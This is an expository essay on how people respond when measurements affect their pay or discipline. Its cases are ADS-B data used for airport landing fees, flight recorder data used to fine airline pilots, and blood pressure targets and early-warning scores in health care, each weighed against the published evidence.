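AOPA first argues that the government broke a promise. AOPA had supported the 2020 requirement largely because of assurances that the data would be used only for air traffic safety and efficiency. Coon compares the billing to looking up a stranger's home address from a car's number plate. The comparison is imperfect, since US toll roads photograph number plates and bill the registered owner. But unlike a driver who hides a number plate, a pilot who switches off the broadcast becomes harder for others to detect.

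Coon also disputes that the fees are needed for safety. Pilots already pay federal fuel taxes, 19 cents a gallon for piston aircraft, and Congress has raised annual federal grants for airport projects to $4 billion. He suspects that landing fees mostly help fund local operating budgets, and asks how much of each fee the billing company keeps. The airports' own brief partly supports him. In it, they say the fees maintain airport operations as well as safety-critical infrastructure, and they object to a proposed rule limiting how airports spend them.

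Landing fees already existed in law, but AOPA wrote in a 2024 letter that they had not been feasible at many airports until ADS-B arrived. An airport may always have had the right to charge small planes for landing, but identifying every one of them cost too much. ADS-B makes the fee practical at such an airport, and pilots experience it as a new charge.

AOPA's main reply is that airports may go on charging as long as they identify the aircraft some other way. That seems a good answer to the claim that the data cannot be separated, because a ban on one use does not require a second set of data. An airport could keep using ADS-B records to investigate noise complaints while billing from photographs. Pilots would also have no reason to switch off their broadcasts to avoid fees, because they cannot turn off the airport's camera. Airports would still have to pay for equipment good enough to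 work without ADS-B, and they might miss some landings. AOPA's reply is weaker on enforcement. Another reader of Coon's article objected that an airport could use the broadcasts and deny it.

### Separation by law

Congress has already restricted the use of ADS-B data to investigate pilots. AOPA's *Bills to stop ADS-B misuse introduced in Congress* describes the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 as barring the agency from starting investigations based solely on that data. This limit is narrower than Baker's description of the act, which was that it prohibits the FAA from using ADS-B data to investigate pilots. If someone reports a dangerously low flight, for example, the FAA can still consult the aircraft's track. The aim resembles that of the rules that protect recorded flight data. The restriction may also make it harder to pursue pilots who switch off ADS-B. A track that stops a few miles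 from an airport is itself ADS-B data, so the FAA might first need a controller's report or a photograph.

The 2024 law did not restrict billing, but three states have since done so. Montana's governor signed the first of these laws on 8 May 2025. Florida's law also covers charges for entering a set radius around an airport, according to AVweb's *Florida Lawmakers Target ADS-B Use For Landing Fees*. Only Louisiana's law is reported to include a penalty, a fine of up to $500 per violation (Ryan, 2026, *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing*). The state's airport managers opposed the law, though they knew of no Louisiana airport that used ADS-B to collect fees from noncommercial private flyers.

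All three state laws cover only light aircraft flying under Part 91, the federal rules for private flying, but the federal proposals have no weight limit.

| Measure | Aircraft covered | Use of ADS-B data it bars | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana HB 571 | 9,000 lb or less, Part 91 | Calculating or collecting fees | Signed May 2025 |
| Florida SB 422 | 12,499 lb or less, Part 91 | Calculating or collecting airport charges | Effective date July 2026 |
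| Louisiana HB 730 | Under 12,500 lb, Part 91 | Calculating or collecting fees or taxes | Effective date August 2026 |
| Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act | Any | Identifying aircraft to charge a fee | Introduced June 2025 |
| ALERT Act, Section 105 | Any | Identifying aircraft to obtain revenue without consent | Passed House April 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act* (2025) would ban the use of position broadcasts for billing and extend the 2024 limit on investigations from the FAA to every federal, state, local, territorial and tribal official. Before charging landing or take-off fees to private and other non-airline aircraft, an airport would have to publish its efforts to cut costs and find other income, along with the fee's likely effect on local flying. It could spend the proceeds only on safety projects for runways and other areas where aircraft operate. The airports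 object to this spending rule, even though Hauptli defended the fees as a source of money for safety.

The bill's sponsors then tried to attach it to the legislation that followed the Washington collision. In October 2025 Senator Ted Budd offered several versions of the bill as amendments to the Senate's ROTOR Act, whose main purpose is to require ADS-B In. AAAE's *Airport Input Needed to Highlight Opposition to Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act* (2026) credits airport lobbying with defeating the amendments. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025 without a billing ban.

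The House took the opposite course with its own bill, the ALERT Act. Section 105, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), forbids using ADS-B data "to identify aircraft for the purpose of obtaining revenue" without the owner's or operator's consent. It keeps the wider limit on investigations but drops the rules on disclosure and spending. A committee amendment to remove the ban failed, and the House passed the bill by 396 votes to 10 on 14 April 2026, according to AAAE's *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions* (2026). The airports argued that Section 105 was unrelated to the NTSB's recommendations after the collision. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, has nonetheless spoken against using ADS-B to collect fees.

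Negotiators from the two chambers announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. It would require aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to also carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031, and would narrow the military's exemption from broadcasting. Neither EconoTimes nor Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, mentions the billing ban, so it is unclear whether the ban survived. EconoTimes reported on 8 December that the agreement merges "revised provisions" of both bills, that the final text was still to come, and that both chambers and the president had yet to approve it.

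## Flight recorder data used to discipline pilots

Airline pilots cannot easily keep a bad landing out of the flight recorder data, whereas a private pilot can switch off ADS-B. But if a reading can cost airline pilots money, they can change how they fly to improve it, or say as little as possible when the airline asks what happened.

### How airlines use recorder data

Besides its crash recorder, an airliner may carry a *quick access recorder* (QAR), which stores flight data that ground staff can easily collect. It samples measurements such as speed and altitude at rates from once every four seconds to 16 times a second (Jeon and Kim, 2024, *Research on Statistical Analysis of Vertical Acceleration Events during Aircraft Landing*). Staff take out a memory card every few days, or the aircraft sends the data over a wireless network.

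Software checks each flight for *exceedances*, which are readings beyond preset limits, such as a heavy touchdown or a steep descent close to the ground. One exceedance may mean little, but a cluster can reveal a hazard that has not yet caused an accident. *Big Data Ensures the Safety Development of China Civil Aviation* (Yu, 2019) describes how Chinese analysts studied ground-proximity warnings at Cangyuan airport, alerted airlines to the risk, and urged equipment manufacturers to correct the terrain database.

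The routine analysis of flight recorder data is called *flight data monitoring* or, in the United States and China, flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The FAA began a trial with volunteer airlines in 1995 and found that it provided objective safety information unavailable from any other source. However, recorder data cannot fully explain an event, so safety analysis also depends on the crew's account. The data can show that an aircraft landed heavily, but the airline may need the crew to say that they were tired or misjudged their height.

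### Fines for firm landings

In 1997 China's aviation regulator, the CAAC, ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders (QARs) to every aircraft that could take one. This was partly to speed up incident investigations, because a crash recorder could spend days in a laboratory being read. The CAAC let each airline decide how to use the data. Many used it to punish pilots, as *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) describes in its account of Shanghai Airlines.

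Airlines graded landings by the peak vertical load at touchdown, measured in *g*. A parked aircraft registers 1 *g*, so 1.6 *g* means a load 60% greater than the aircraft's weight. The table compares a typical Chinese program with the one Shanghai Airlines later adopted.

| Load at touchdown | Typical Chinese program | Shanghai Airlines' later program |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 g (minor) | Counselling | Only trend monitoring, if the crew meets the conditions |
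| 1.6 g (moderate) | Possible fine, suspension and naming to other pilots | Counselling; managers learn the names only if the crew fails to report |
| 1.8 g (severe) | The same | Discipline; other pilots learn the names only if the crew fails to report or the event recurs |
| 2.0 g (severe hard landing) | The same | Suspension, retraining, naming and possibly a fine, even if the crew reports |

Landings below 1.1 g counted as normal. The CAAC investigated those above 2.0 g or with damage, and their consequences fell outside both programs.

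These penalties began at fairly low loads. Jeon and Kim put the manufacturer's hard-landing threshold for the Airbus A320 at 2.6 g. Thresholds differ between aircraft types, but a pilot could evidently be fined for a landing far too gentle to damage the aircraft.

Shanghai Airlines started its program in 2000. Managers called pilots in, punished them and named them in notices to the fleet. Fan Hai-xiang, who directed the airline's flight training centre, told Rosenkrans that crews then said as little as possible, to avoid trouble for themselves or their colleagues. The information the airline did get was often two or three weeks old. Captains also stopped letting first officers fly, because they would also be punished for a first officer's mistake.

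When pilots stayed silent, the landing was still on record, but the airline lacked the explanation it needed to prevent another. The captains' response is a form of displacement, in which the airline gets better readings now because its most experienced pilots make all the landings, but its future captains get less practice. Fan considered this bad for safety and for teamwork in the cockpit. His account is credible because he was describing the failure of his own airline's program, but he did not count the landings first officers lost or link the practice to an accident.

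### The 2005 trial

In 2003 the CAAC asked airlines to create non-punitive programs. Fan visited several in Western countries and proposed something similar to his senior managers. They accepted most of it but insisted on naming pilots after the most serious exceedances. The airline tried out this "conditional nonpunitive" program in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006.

A crew escaped punishment for a minor or moderate exceedance if they reported it within 48 hours, the QAR data matched their report, and they had not had a related exceedance in the previous 12 months. A quality supervisor outside the pilots' management spoke to the crew and decided whether to notify the fleet.

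These rules gave pilots a strong reason to report. Suppose a pilot suspects that a landing reached 1.6 g. If he reports it and the recorder data confirm it, he receives counselling and his managers do not learn his name. If he does not report it and the landing did reach 1.6 g, the data still show it and he loses that protection. If the landing turns out to have been normal, the airline takes no action. Reporting takes him a few minutes at most, so he is better off reporting whenever he is unsure.

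Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. Hard landings accounted for 29% of the reports from the last three years, steep banking for 25%, fast descents for 24% and long landings for 13%. Fan said that the rate of exceedances did not rise and that pilots had become comfortable letting first officers fly again.

Middle managers were less pleased. One, who was responsible for two fleets of Boeing 737s, asked Fan who had made the mistake described in the first anonymous notice. He explained that if it was another manager's pilot, he did not intend to do anything in his own fleets. Fan refused to tell him because he wanted the manager to look for the same problem among his own pilots.

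The jump from 4 reports to 262 is hard to explain by chance, given its size and how closely it coincided with the new policy. But several things changed at once. Reporting became a condition of protection, so some of the increase must be pilots protecting themselves in case the recorder showed a bad reading. According to Rosenkrans, most reports concerned only suspected exceedances. The 1,518 reports from the three years led to 77 notices to the fleet, about one for every 20 reports. Reporting also became easier. The four reports in 2004 all came through one channel, those in 2005 through two and those in 2007 through three.

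Fan's statement about the exceedance rate is harder to assess. Rosenkrans gives no rates or number of flights, and all the evidence comes from an airline whose program the CAAC was promoting as a benchmark. Pilots' representatives also helped decide what counted as an exceedance, and if the limits changed between 2004 and 2007, the rate could have stayed steady even though flying had changed. Taken at face value, the steady rate is evidence against the fear that pilots would become careless without punishment. It does not show that landings became safer, although keeping it steady might have been an improvement if first officers were making more of the landings.

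### Soft landings and long landings

Just before touchdown, pilots raise the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the *flare*. A pilot who fears a hard landing can prolong the flare, floating above the runway until the wheels touch gently. This lowers the load reading but leaves less runway to stop on.

Floating uses up runway quickly. Yu describes a study of 2,697 landings at Dali airport in which the average approach speed was 136 knots, or about 70 metres a second. At that speed, three extra seconds in the air use about 210 metres of runway. That may be harmless on a long, dry runway, but on a short or wet one the pilot could need that distance to avoid an *overrun*, in which the aircraft runs off the end.

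Overruns are one kind of *excursion*, an accident in which an aircraft leaves the runway or taxiway. Jeon and Kim cite airline industry figures in which excursions made up 25% of accidents and hard landings about 13%. If fines reduce hard landings by making long landings more common, they may make flying more dangerous overall.

Three pieces of research are relevant to this argument, but none tests it fully. Jeon and Kim examined about 340,000 A320 flights by one airline between 2019 and 2023. They found that a faster descent made a high touchdown load more likely and a higher nose angle made it less likely, and they identified late flares and low approach paths as the main causes. In their introduction, they say that some foreign airlines fine captains for high loads, and that this may lead to long flares and keep first officers from landing. They did not test this by comparing pilots who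 faced fines with pilots who did not.

*An analysis of flight Quick Access Recorder (QAR) data and its applications* (Wang, Wu and Sun, 2014) divided 128 flights into normal and long landings and found that the flare affected touchdown distance more than any other operation. Together with the Korean results, this makes displacement plausible, because the manoeuvre that softens a landing also largely determines where it happens. But the paper also suggests that pulling the controls back faster and steadily probably helps a pilot to flare well, so better technique might improve both measures. It did not study punishment either.

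The most direct claim comes from ICAO's *Focused Discussion* (2024), produced by a regional safety group of the United Nations aviation agency working with Boeing. Its summary states that the emphasis on avoiding hard landings, together with fear of punishment, "has led to longer landing distances", but the paper later says only that such policies "may" lead to long flares and missed touchdown zones. Of the 570,000 Boeing 737 flights in its data, 99.97% had touchdown loads below the level that calls for a structural inspection, and roughly 170 had loads above it. This is good evidence that airlines overestimate the danger of firm landings, but the paper gives no touchdown distances.

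ICAO advises airlines not to use touchdown load as a safety indicator or to score pilots on it. Airlines can instead monitor landing distance as well as touchdown load, as Shanghai Airlines was already doing under its punitive program. Pilots then have less reason to float to avoid a hard landing, provided that the airline penalizes long landings as heavily as hard ones. They also have two numbers to worry about during the few seconds of the flare.

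Airlines could test the displacement claim with data they already have. QAR data can show both touchdown load and touchdown distance, so an analyst could see whether landings got softer and longer after an airline introduced fines, and whether the change reversed when it dropped them. The analyst could compare the results with those of similar airlines that didn't change their policy. The analyst would also need to compare landings on the same runways, because *A study of normal operational landing performance* (2007) found that available runway length strongly influences how aircraft land.

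### Virgin Atlantic's fuel experiment

Airlines can also use recorder data to change pilots' behaviour without punishing anyone. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *A New Approach to an Age-Old Problem*, ran an experiment with all 335 eligible captains at Virgin Atlantic from February to September 2014. They measured whether captains loaded the right amount of fuel, used no more fuel in flight than planned, and shut down at least one engine while taxiing to the gate. The taxiing data came from quick access recorder (QAR) cards.

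The researchers randomly assigned the captains to four groups. A control group knew that the airline was measuring their fuel use but received no feedback. Captains in the second group received a monthly report on their own performance. The third also got personal targets, set 25% above their earlier performance and capped at 90% of flights. For the fourth group, the researchers added a £10 donation to charity for each target met.

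Targets worked better than information alone. Among captains with targets, the share of flights that met the in-flight fuel standard was 3.7 percentage points higher than in the control group, after allowing for earlier differences, and the share that taxied with an engine off was nearly 10 points higher. Information alone raised engine-off taxiing by 8.1 points but had no clear effect on the other two measures. The donations added no clear benefit beyond that of the targets. Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the three treatments saved between 266,000 and 704,000 kilograms of fuel.

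The control group changed far more. Its captains met the in-flight standard on 31.1% of flights before the experiment and 47.6% during it, and engine-off taxiing rose from 35.2% to 50.7%. The researchers attribute this to the captains knowing they were being watched, and put the total saving at more than 6.8 million kilograms. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because every captain knew about the study, so it rests on comparing one period with another, as at Shanghai Airlines. Allowing for an earlier upward trend lowered the estimated effect on taxiing by 8.7 percentage points.

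Gosnell and colleagues found no sign that captains had interfered with the data. Taxi records were missing for 37% of flights, which would be a concern if captains could choose which flights went unrecorded. The researchers attributed the gaps to technical faults, such as full or corrupted memory cards, and found no significant link between missing records and the group a captain was in.

The experiment could not show whether the treatments affected safety, because none of the flights had a fuel-related incident or diversion. Even with no such events in all 42,012 flights in the data, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about one in 14,000. The experiment covered only eight of the 27 months, and each treatment group flew a fraction of those flights.

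Some features of the design probably reduced the risk. The airline promised captains that their results would not affect their pay or careers, that there would be no league table, and that flight managers would not see individual captains' results. It accepted captains' decisions to carry more fuel when conditions called for it. A flight met the fuel-loading target only if its load was within 200 kilograms of the calculated amount, so a captain could not improve his score by carrying too little. A landing score that always improves with a softer touchdown has no limit beyond which a softer landing stops earning a better score.

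### Rules against punitive use

The FAA wrote protection for pilots into federal law after airlines and pilot associations said they would otherwise stop taking part in flight data programs. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), codified as 14 CFR 13.401, bars the agency from using data from an approved program in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must send the FAA summary statistics and report each correction it makes.

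The FAA can withdraw its approval if an airline fails to fix a hazard that the data reveal or to correct a continuing pattern of violations. The airline then loses protection for data it collects afterwards, but data it has already collected stay protected, as pilots were promised. The rule restricts only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining its pilots.

Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, requires airlines that fly aircraft above a certain size to run a flight data analysis program. The program must be non-punitive and protect its sources, according to the guidelines of Japan's civil aviation bureau, *飛行データ解析プログラム実施に関する指針* (2008). Under Annex 19, states should keep safety data out of disciplinary and legal proceedings against staff, except in cases of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime. An authority may also release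 data if it decides that the benefit to justice or safety outweighs the likely harm to future reporting. The exception for gross negligence goes further than the American rule, because a pilot can be grossly negligent without meaning to break any rule.

Chinese policy has moved in the same direction, but it leaves much to the airlines. The definitions annex to the country's airline operating rules, *附件A 定义*, describes flight data analysis as a way to find hazards and lists uses such as improving training, but not discipline. The safety information rules, *民用航空安全信息管理规定* (2016), prohibit using the amount of safety information an organisation produces as the only standard for judging its safety. This gives airlines some reassurance that a rise in reports like Shanghai's, from 4 to 716, will not count against them.

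The same rules make China's national voluntary reporting system non-punitive, but it does not accept reports of accidents or other events that airlines must report. Individuals who fail to report those events face fines of up to 1,000 yuan.

The CAAC now also collects QAR data itself, which it did not do when Rosenkrans wrote. By 2019 it was receiving data from more than 16,000 flights a day. Its analysts identified 647 serious "red events" in 2018 and compared them with what airlines had reported. The regulator can therefore independently check whether airlines are withholding reports. A bad reading also matters more to an airline, which may now have to explain it to the government.

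Interest in scoring pilots continues. *Pilot Safety Performance Evaluation Based on Quick Access Recorder Data* (Li, Pan and Li, 2025) turns QAR readings into indicators of individual pilots' safety performance. An airline could use such indicators to decide who needs training, but it could just as easily use them to set bonuses or fines.

China's newest safety management rules, *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. They require each airline's safety policy to state which behaviour is unacceptable and when discipline does not apply, and they require the CAAC to set principles for protecting safety data. They do not mention flight data monitoring or specify which exceedances should be exempt, so whether a pilot risks a fine for a 1.6 g landing may still depend on the airline.

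## Blood pressure readings used to pay doctors

In some health systems, a medical practice's income depends on the blood pressure readings in its patients' records. A reading usually enters the record only when a doctor or nurse types it in, whereas a flight recorder stores a hard landing whether or not the pilot wants it to.

### One reading with two uses

Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), such as 150/90. The first, *systolic* pressure, is the peak when the heart beats. The second, *diastolic* pressure, is the low point between beats. Lasting high pressure, or *hypertension*, raises the risk of strokes and heart attacks. Most people with it feel nothing, so the reading is often the only warning. A doctor may prescribe a second drug at a systolic reading of 156 but leave the treatment unchanged at 148.

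In April 2004 the United Kingdom began to pay family doctors partly by results, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF). Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues report in *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension* that payments could reach 25% of a doctor's income and that 99.6% of family doctors took part. One of the scheme's 136 indicators was the share of hypertension patients whose blood pressure was 150/90 or lower.

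The United States has a similar measure, the National Committee for Quality Assurance's *Controlling High Blood Pressure*. The 2026 version measures the share of patients aged 18 to 85 with hypertension whose most recent reading is below 140/90. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, includes it among the measures that can raise or lower a doctor's payments.

A reading of exactly 150 meets the British target, but a reading of exactly 140 misses the American one. Staff who read a dial by eye often round to a number ending in zero. In Britain, rounding 152 to 150 turns a miss into a success, even when nobody means to cheat. In the United States, rounding 138 to 140 turns a success into a miss. An excess of 150s in British records is therefore only weak evidence that staff shaded readings to meet the target, but this rounding cannot explain an excess of 138s in American records.

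### The pile-up at the target

When payment depends on a blood pressure target, recorded readings may cluster just below it. The shape of the cluster helps distinguish better treatment from readings nudged down to meet the target. If patients get more effective drugs, readings should drop across the whole range. If doctors increase the dose only until a patient meets the target, some readings would cluster below it, but they would be spread out because a person's blood pressure varies by several points between readings. A sharp peak at one or two values is more likely to come from how people record the readings.

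The last digits of British readings give some evidence of this. In records covering 250,000 patients over ten years, zero became a much less common final digit, so recording grew more exact overall. But the payment targets were associated with more readings ending in the even digit just below the target. For systolic pressure, the odds of that digit were 1.47 times as high in diabetes and 1.65 times as high in chronic kidney disease. For diastolic pressure, they were 1.48 times as high in kidney disease and 1.19 times as high in diabetes, though the diabetes result could be chance. If a fifth of readings would otherwise end in that digit, an odds ratio of 1.65 raises the share to about 29%.

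Stronger evidence comes from a period when the UK temporarily tightened the target for younger hypertension patients. Analysts could compare them with patients whose target had not changed, and could look at prescriptions as well as readings. Across the records of 107,148 people, doctors responded in several ways:

- The share of patients on blood pressure drugs rose by 1.2 percentage points.
- Repeat measurements rose by 1.9 points overall, and by 8.8 points when the first reading missed the new target.
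- Doctors exempted an extra 0.8% of patients from the performance figures.
- The share of patients with a reading exactly at the new limit rose by 3.1 points, to 16.6%.

The extra prescriptions are real treatment, since a doctor cannot produce them by rounding blood pressure readings. The jump at exactly the new limit is hard to explain by treatment alone, so the same doctors seem to have both treated patients more and recorded some readings as lower than they were.

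When a practice exempts a patient, the patient's blood pressure reading stays accurate but no longer counts toward the practice's pay. *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Pape, Huckvale and colleagues, 2015) evaluated a local British scheme that paid practices extra for meeting stricter targets. Practices met the targets more often, but mainly because they excluded more patients.

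### Did patients benefit?

Serumaga and colleagues followed 470,725 UK hypertension patients from 2000 to 2007 and tested whether trends in their care and health changed when the payments began. They found no significant change in how often doctors measured blood pressure, how many drugs they prescribed, or the share of measured patients with controlled pressure. Strokes, heart attacks, kidney failure, heart failure and deaths also continued on their earlier trends. Nearly every practice joined the scheme, so the researchers had no unpaid comparison group. New national treatment guidelines also appeared two months after the payments started.

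Thomas (2016), in *Incentives paid to UK doctors to improve health care have little impact*, describes a later analysis in which researchers combined data from 27 high-income countries without such payments into an artificial "United Kingdom" for comparison. Deaths fell slightly more in the real one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scheme cost £5.86 billion in its first seven years, according to the University of York (2016).

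These results are evidence against both a large benefit and a large harm. They do not rule out that better treatment helped some patients while others went untreated because their blood pressure was recorded as lower than it was.

Scotland ended the payments in 2016 but kept collecting the data for three years, while England went on paying. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared the two countries in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. Three years after the payments ended, recorded blood pressure control among Scottish hypertension patients was 13.7 percentage points lower than if it had followed the trend in England. The share of heart patients taking drugs to prevent clots hardly differed.

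Morales and colleagues think that much of the fall came from changes in record-keeping. Prescriptions and laboratory results enter the British record automatically, but staff can enter a blood pressure reading either in a coded field, which counts toward the target, or in free text, which doesn't count but is visible to other clinicians. A practice could therefore withhold an unwelcome reading from the payer without hiding it from the next doctor. Once the payments stopped, staff also had less reason to put good readings in the coded field.

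The two studies' results may differ partly because they counted patients differently. Serumaga and colleagues counted only patients with a reading, whereas in the Scottish figures a patient with no recent coded reading counts as uncontrolled. If staff stopped coding readings, the Scottish share of patients with controlled blood pressure would fall even if nobody's blood pressure had changed. Morales and colleagues conclude that care itself probably got slightly worse, and they recommend that future evaluations also collect data on blood pressure prescriptions.

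Evidence from the United States is more favourable to paying doctors. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* gives the results of a randomised trial that Petersen and colleagues ran at 12 hospital sites. Over 20 months, the share of patients who met the trial's main measure rose by 8.8 percentage points when individual doctors received payments, against 0.5 points without payments. However, *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes* reports that use of the recommended drugs did not change significantly compared with the unpaid group, and that the gain had disappeared 18 months after the payments ended.

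The trial's measure gave doctors less reason to record falsely low readings than the British target did. Doctors earned credit for a patient if the pressure was under control or if they responded appropriately to a high reading. A doctor who honestly recorded 156 could still earn credit by changing the prescription.

*Association of Economic Policies With Hypertension Management and Control* reviews seven studies of financial incentives, all of which found better treatment and control. The schemes differ widely, and one paid patients rather than doctors. Recorded control can be doubted for the same reasons as in Britain, but several of the studies also found more prescribing or better use of medicines, which is more convincing evidence than recorded control.

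Payment could also harm patients even if the readings stay accurate. In *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension*, a doctor from the US trial worried that aggressive treatment would make frail older patients fall and break their hips. The trial found no significant change in the number of patients whose pressure dropped too low.

### Measuring again until the reading passes

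A practice can also improve its figures using only genuine readings. Suppose a patient's true average systolic pressure is 145, and single readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8. The chance that one reading falls below 140 is Φ((140 − 145)/8), or about 27%. If a nurse takes three independent readings and the payment rule counts the lowest, the chance that the counted reading falls below 140 is 1 − 0.734³, or about 60%.

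A rule that counts the most recent reading gives the same result if the nurse repeats the measurement only when a reading is 140 or higher, and stops after three readings. The last reading is then below 140 whenever any of the three would have been, so the chance of passing is again 60%.

The table compares this patient with one whose true average is 135.

| What counts | True average 145, recorded as controlled | True average 135, recorded as uncontrolled |
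|---|---|---|
| One reading | 27% | 27% |
| Lowest of three | 60% | 2% |
| Average of three | 14% | 14% |

Counting the lowest reading protects practices from unfair failures, but it also passes most patients who are slightly above the limit. Averaging the readings reduces both errors. Real readings taken minutes apart are not fully independent, so repeating them has less effect than in the table.

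Doctors have good medical reason to repeat a reading, because many patients are tense when they arrive and their pressure falls as they rest. Kottke, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program*, studied 11 US clinics that told nurses to repeat any reading of 130/80 or above after five minutes' rest. After the clinics switched to automatic cuffs, 69.9% of all readings were below 140/90, compared with 81.5% of the last readings at each visit. Part of the gap arises because patients with high pressure contribute more readings to the first figure. The rest could be due to relaxation, luck or selection, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed. Repeating only readings of 140/90 or above is a problem, because a patient whose systolic pressure is really 145 but happens to read 138 the first time is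 not measured again.

### How hospital readings trigger help

Hospitals monitor blood pressure and other vital signs for warnings of sudden decline. British hospitals combine these signs in the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2). *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025) describes how it works. Staff score breathing rate, blood oxygen, systolic pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature from 0 to 3 by how abnormal each is, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. They respond to a low total with more frequent checks and to a high total by calling a specialist team.

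A high score means staff must measure more often, call colleagues and perhaps wake a doctor, though the score is not a payment target. Staff also have reason to distrust some alerts. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite a Dutch unit that had 19 false alerts for every true deterioration.

Small recording errors can move the score in either direction:

| True value | Recorded value | True points | Recorded points |
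|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 36.8 °C | 36.0 °C | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 39.2 °C | 36.0 °C | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure 104 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Pulse 112 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 breaths a minute | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Rounding systolic pressure to the nearest ten can only raise the score, because each low-pressure band ends at a multiple of ten. Rounding a fast pulse can only lower the score. The breathing error can happen when a nurse counts 10 breaths in half a minute and doubles the result. If a patient had both the pulse and breathing errors in the table, the total would be three points too low, and staff could end up doing an extra check instead of calling for help.

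### Rounded, guessed or shaded?

*The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* (Jackson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.4 million sets of vital signs from four Oxford hospitals. Staff read most values from a machine and typed them into a tablet on the same stand. They rounded only about 2% of blood pressure and pulse readings to the nearest ten.

Among temperature readings, by contrast, exactly 36.0 °C made up 15% of the total, far more than a smooth distribution would produce. Jackson and colleagues estimate that 11.3% of all temperatures were wrongly entered as 36.0, or about three in four of the recorded 36.0s. The thermometer was separate from the main machine, and they suspect that staff sometimes entered a normal-looking value without taking the temperature. A 36.0 was much more common after a normal reading than after an abnormal one, which fits that explanation.

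This does not show that staff adjusted values to avoid a trigger. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility, because an abnormal value may require extra action, but they did not test it. The choice of 36.0 even suggests otherwise, because it adds a point on the NEWS2 scale. Someone who wanted to keep the score down would have picked 36.5, which adds none.

Scoring mistakes on paper charts do not show intent either. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients, on a chart older than NEWS2. In a third of the sets that should have triggered an alert, staff had not recorded a high enough score. Mistakes were most common when a patient who had been scoring zero began to get worse. Staff scored 55% of those sets wrongly, compared with 3% while the patient was stable.

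Some of these mistakes may have reflected good judgement. After a missed alert, the next set of observations was normal enough that it did not trigger an alert in 73% of cases, compared with 46% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues infer that nurses were using information the score left out, and suggest adding points to the score for staff concern. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues describe a later trial that let nurses adjust the score up or down after examining the patient, which gives them less reason to alter the reading behind it. Deaths within 30 days were no worse than with the ordinary score.

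The closest evidence that people shade readings to avoid triggering a required action comes from pregnancy care outside hospital. In *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements*, von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) examined 911,500 systolic and diastolic values from 51,875 women in South Asia and Africa. In one group of trials, health workers had to start referring a woman to a clinic or hospital if her systolic reading reached 140. The researchers tested for a sudden break in the number of readings at 140 and found too few at or above it in Pakistan and Mozambique, but not in Nigeria.

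The referral rule may not explain the missing readings. The same pattern appeared in a separate Mozambican study with no such rule, and Indian health workers seemed, if anything, to favour readings at the threshold. The researchers could not ask the workers why. They still treat the missing readings as a safety warning, since some women at risk may not have been referred. Nigeria was the only trial site whose device showed a coloured warning light that others in the room could see. The light may have discouraged workers from avoiding readings at the threshold, but the sites differed in many other ways.

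### What a prediction model learns from these records

Hospitals can also feed vital signs into software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Jackson and colleagues warn that such tools may need to allow for recording errors, though they did not measure how these errors affect any model's predictions.

Their findings suggest that a model trained on these records could learn to treat a recorded 36.0 as a sign of safety, because it often means that a nurse thought the patient looked well. The model's prediction might be accurate because it would reflect the nurse's judgement. If the hospital then installed thermometers that send their readings directly, 36.0 would mean only a temperature, and the model would lose that information without anyone noticing.

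In Clifton and colleagues' data, incomplete sets of readings were twice as likely as complete ones to contain values that should have caused an alert, so a program that fills each gap with a typical normal value would make some of the sickest patients look healthier. Staff at one Oxford hospital were also considerably more likely than those at another to enter 36.0, even after the researchers allowed for the kinds of patients each treated, so a model tested at one site may perform differently at another.

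### Letting the cuff write the record

With an automatic cuff, staff don't have to listen through a stethoscope and judge where the needle stood. When 11 clinics studied by Kottke and colleagues replaced manual gauges with automatic cuffs in 2012, average systolic pressure rose by 5.1 mmHg after adjustment for patients' characteristics and the season. The share of readings below 140/90 fell from 84.3% to 69.9%. Over the next three years, 23.4% of patients had a diagnosis of hypertension, up from 19.1% before the change. The later patients were also slightly older and sicker, so better measurement may not account for the whole increase.

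A jump in readings when the equipment changed is good evidence that the method of measurement affected them. It does not show that payment had pushed the manual readings down, and the clinics had no independent reading to show which method was right. Automatic cuffs do not always give higher readings. Kottke and colleagues cite a review in which automatic readings averaged 14.5 mmHg lower than routine ones, probably in part because patients sat alone and the device took several measurements.

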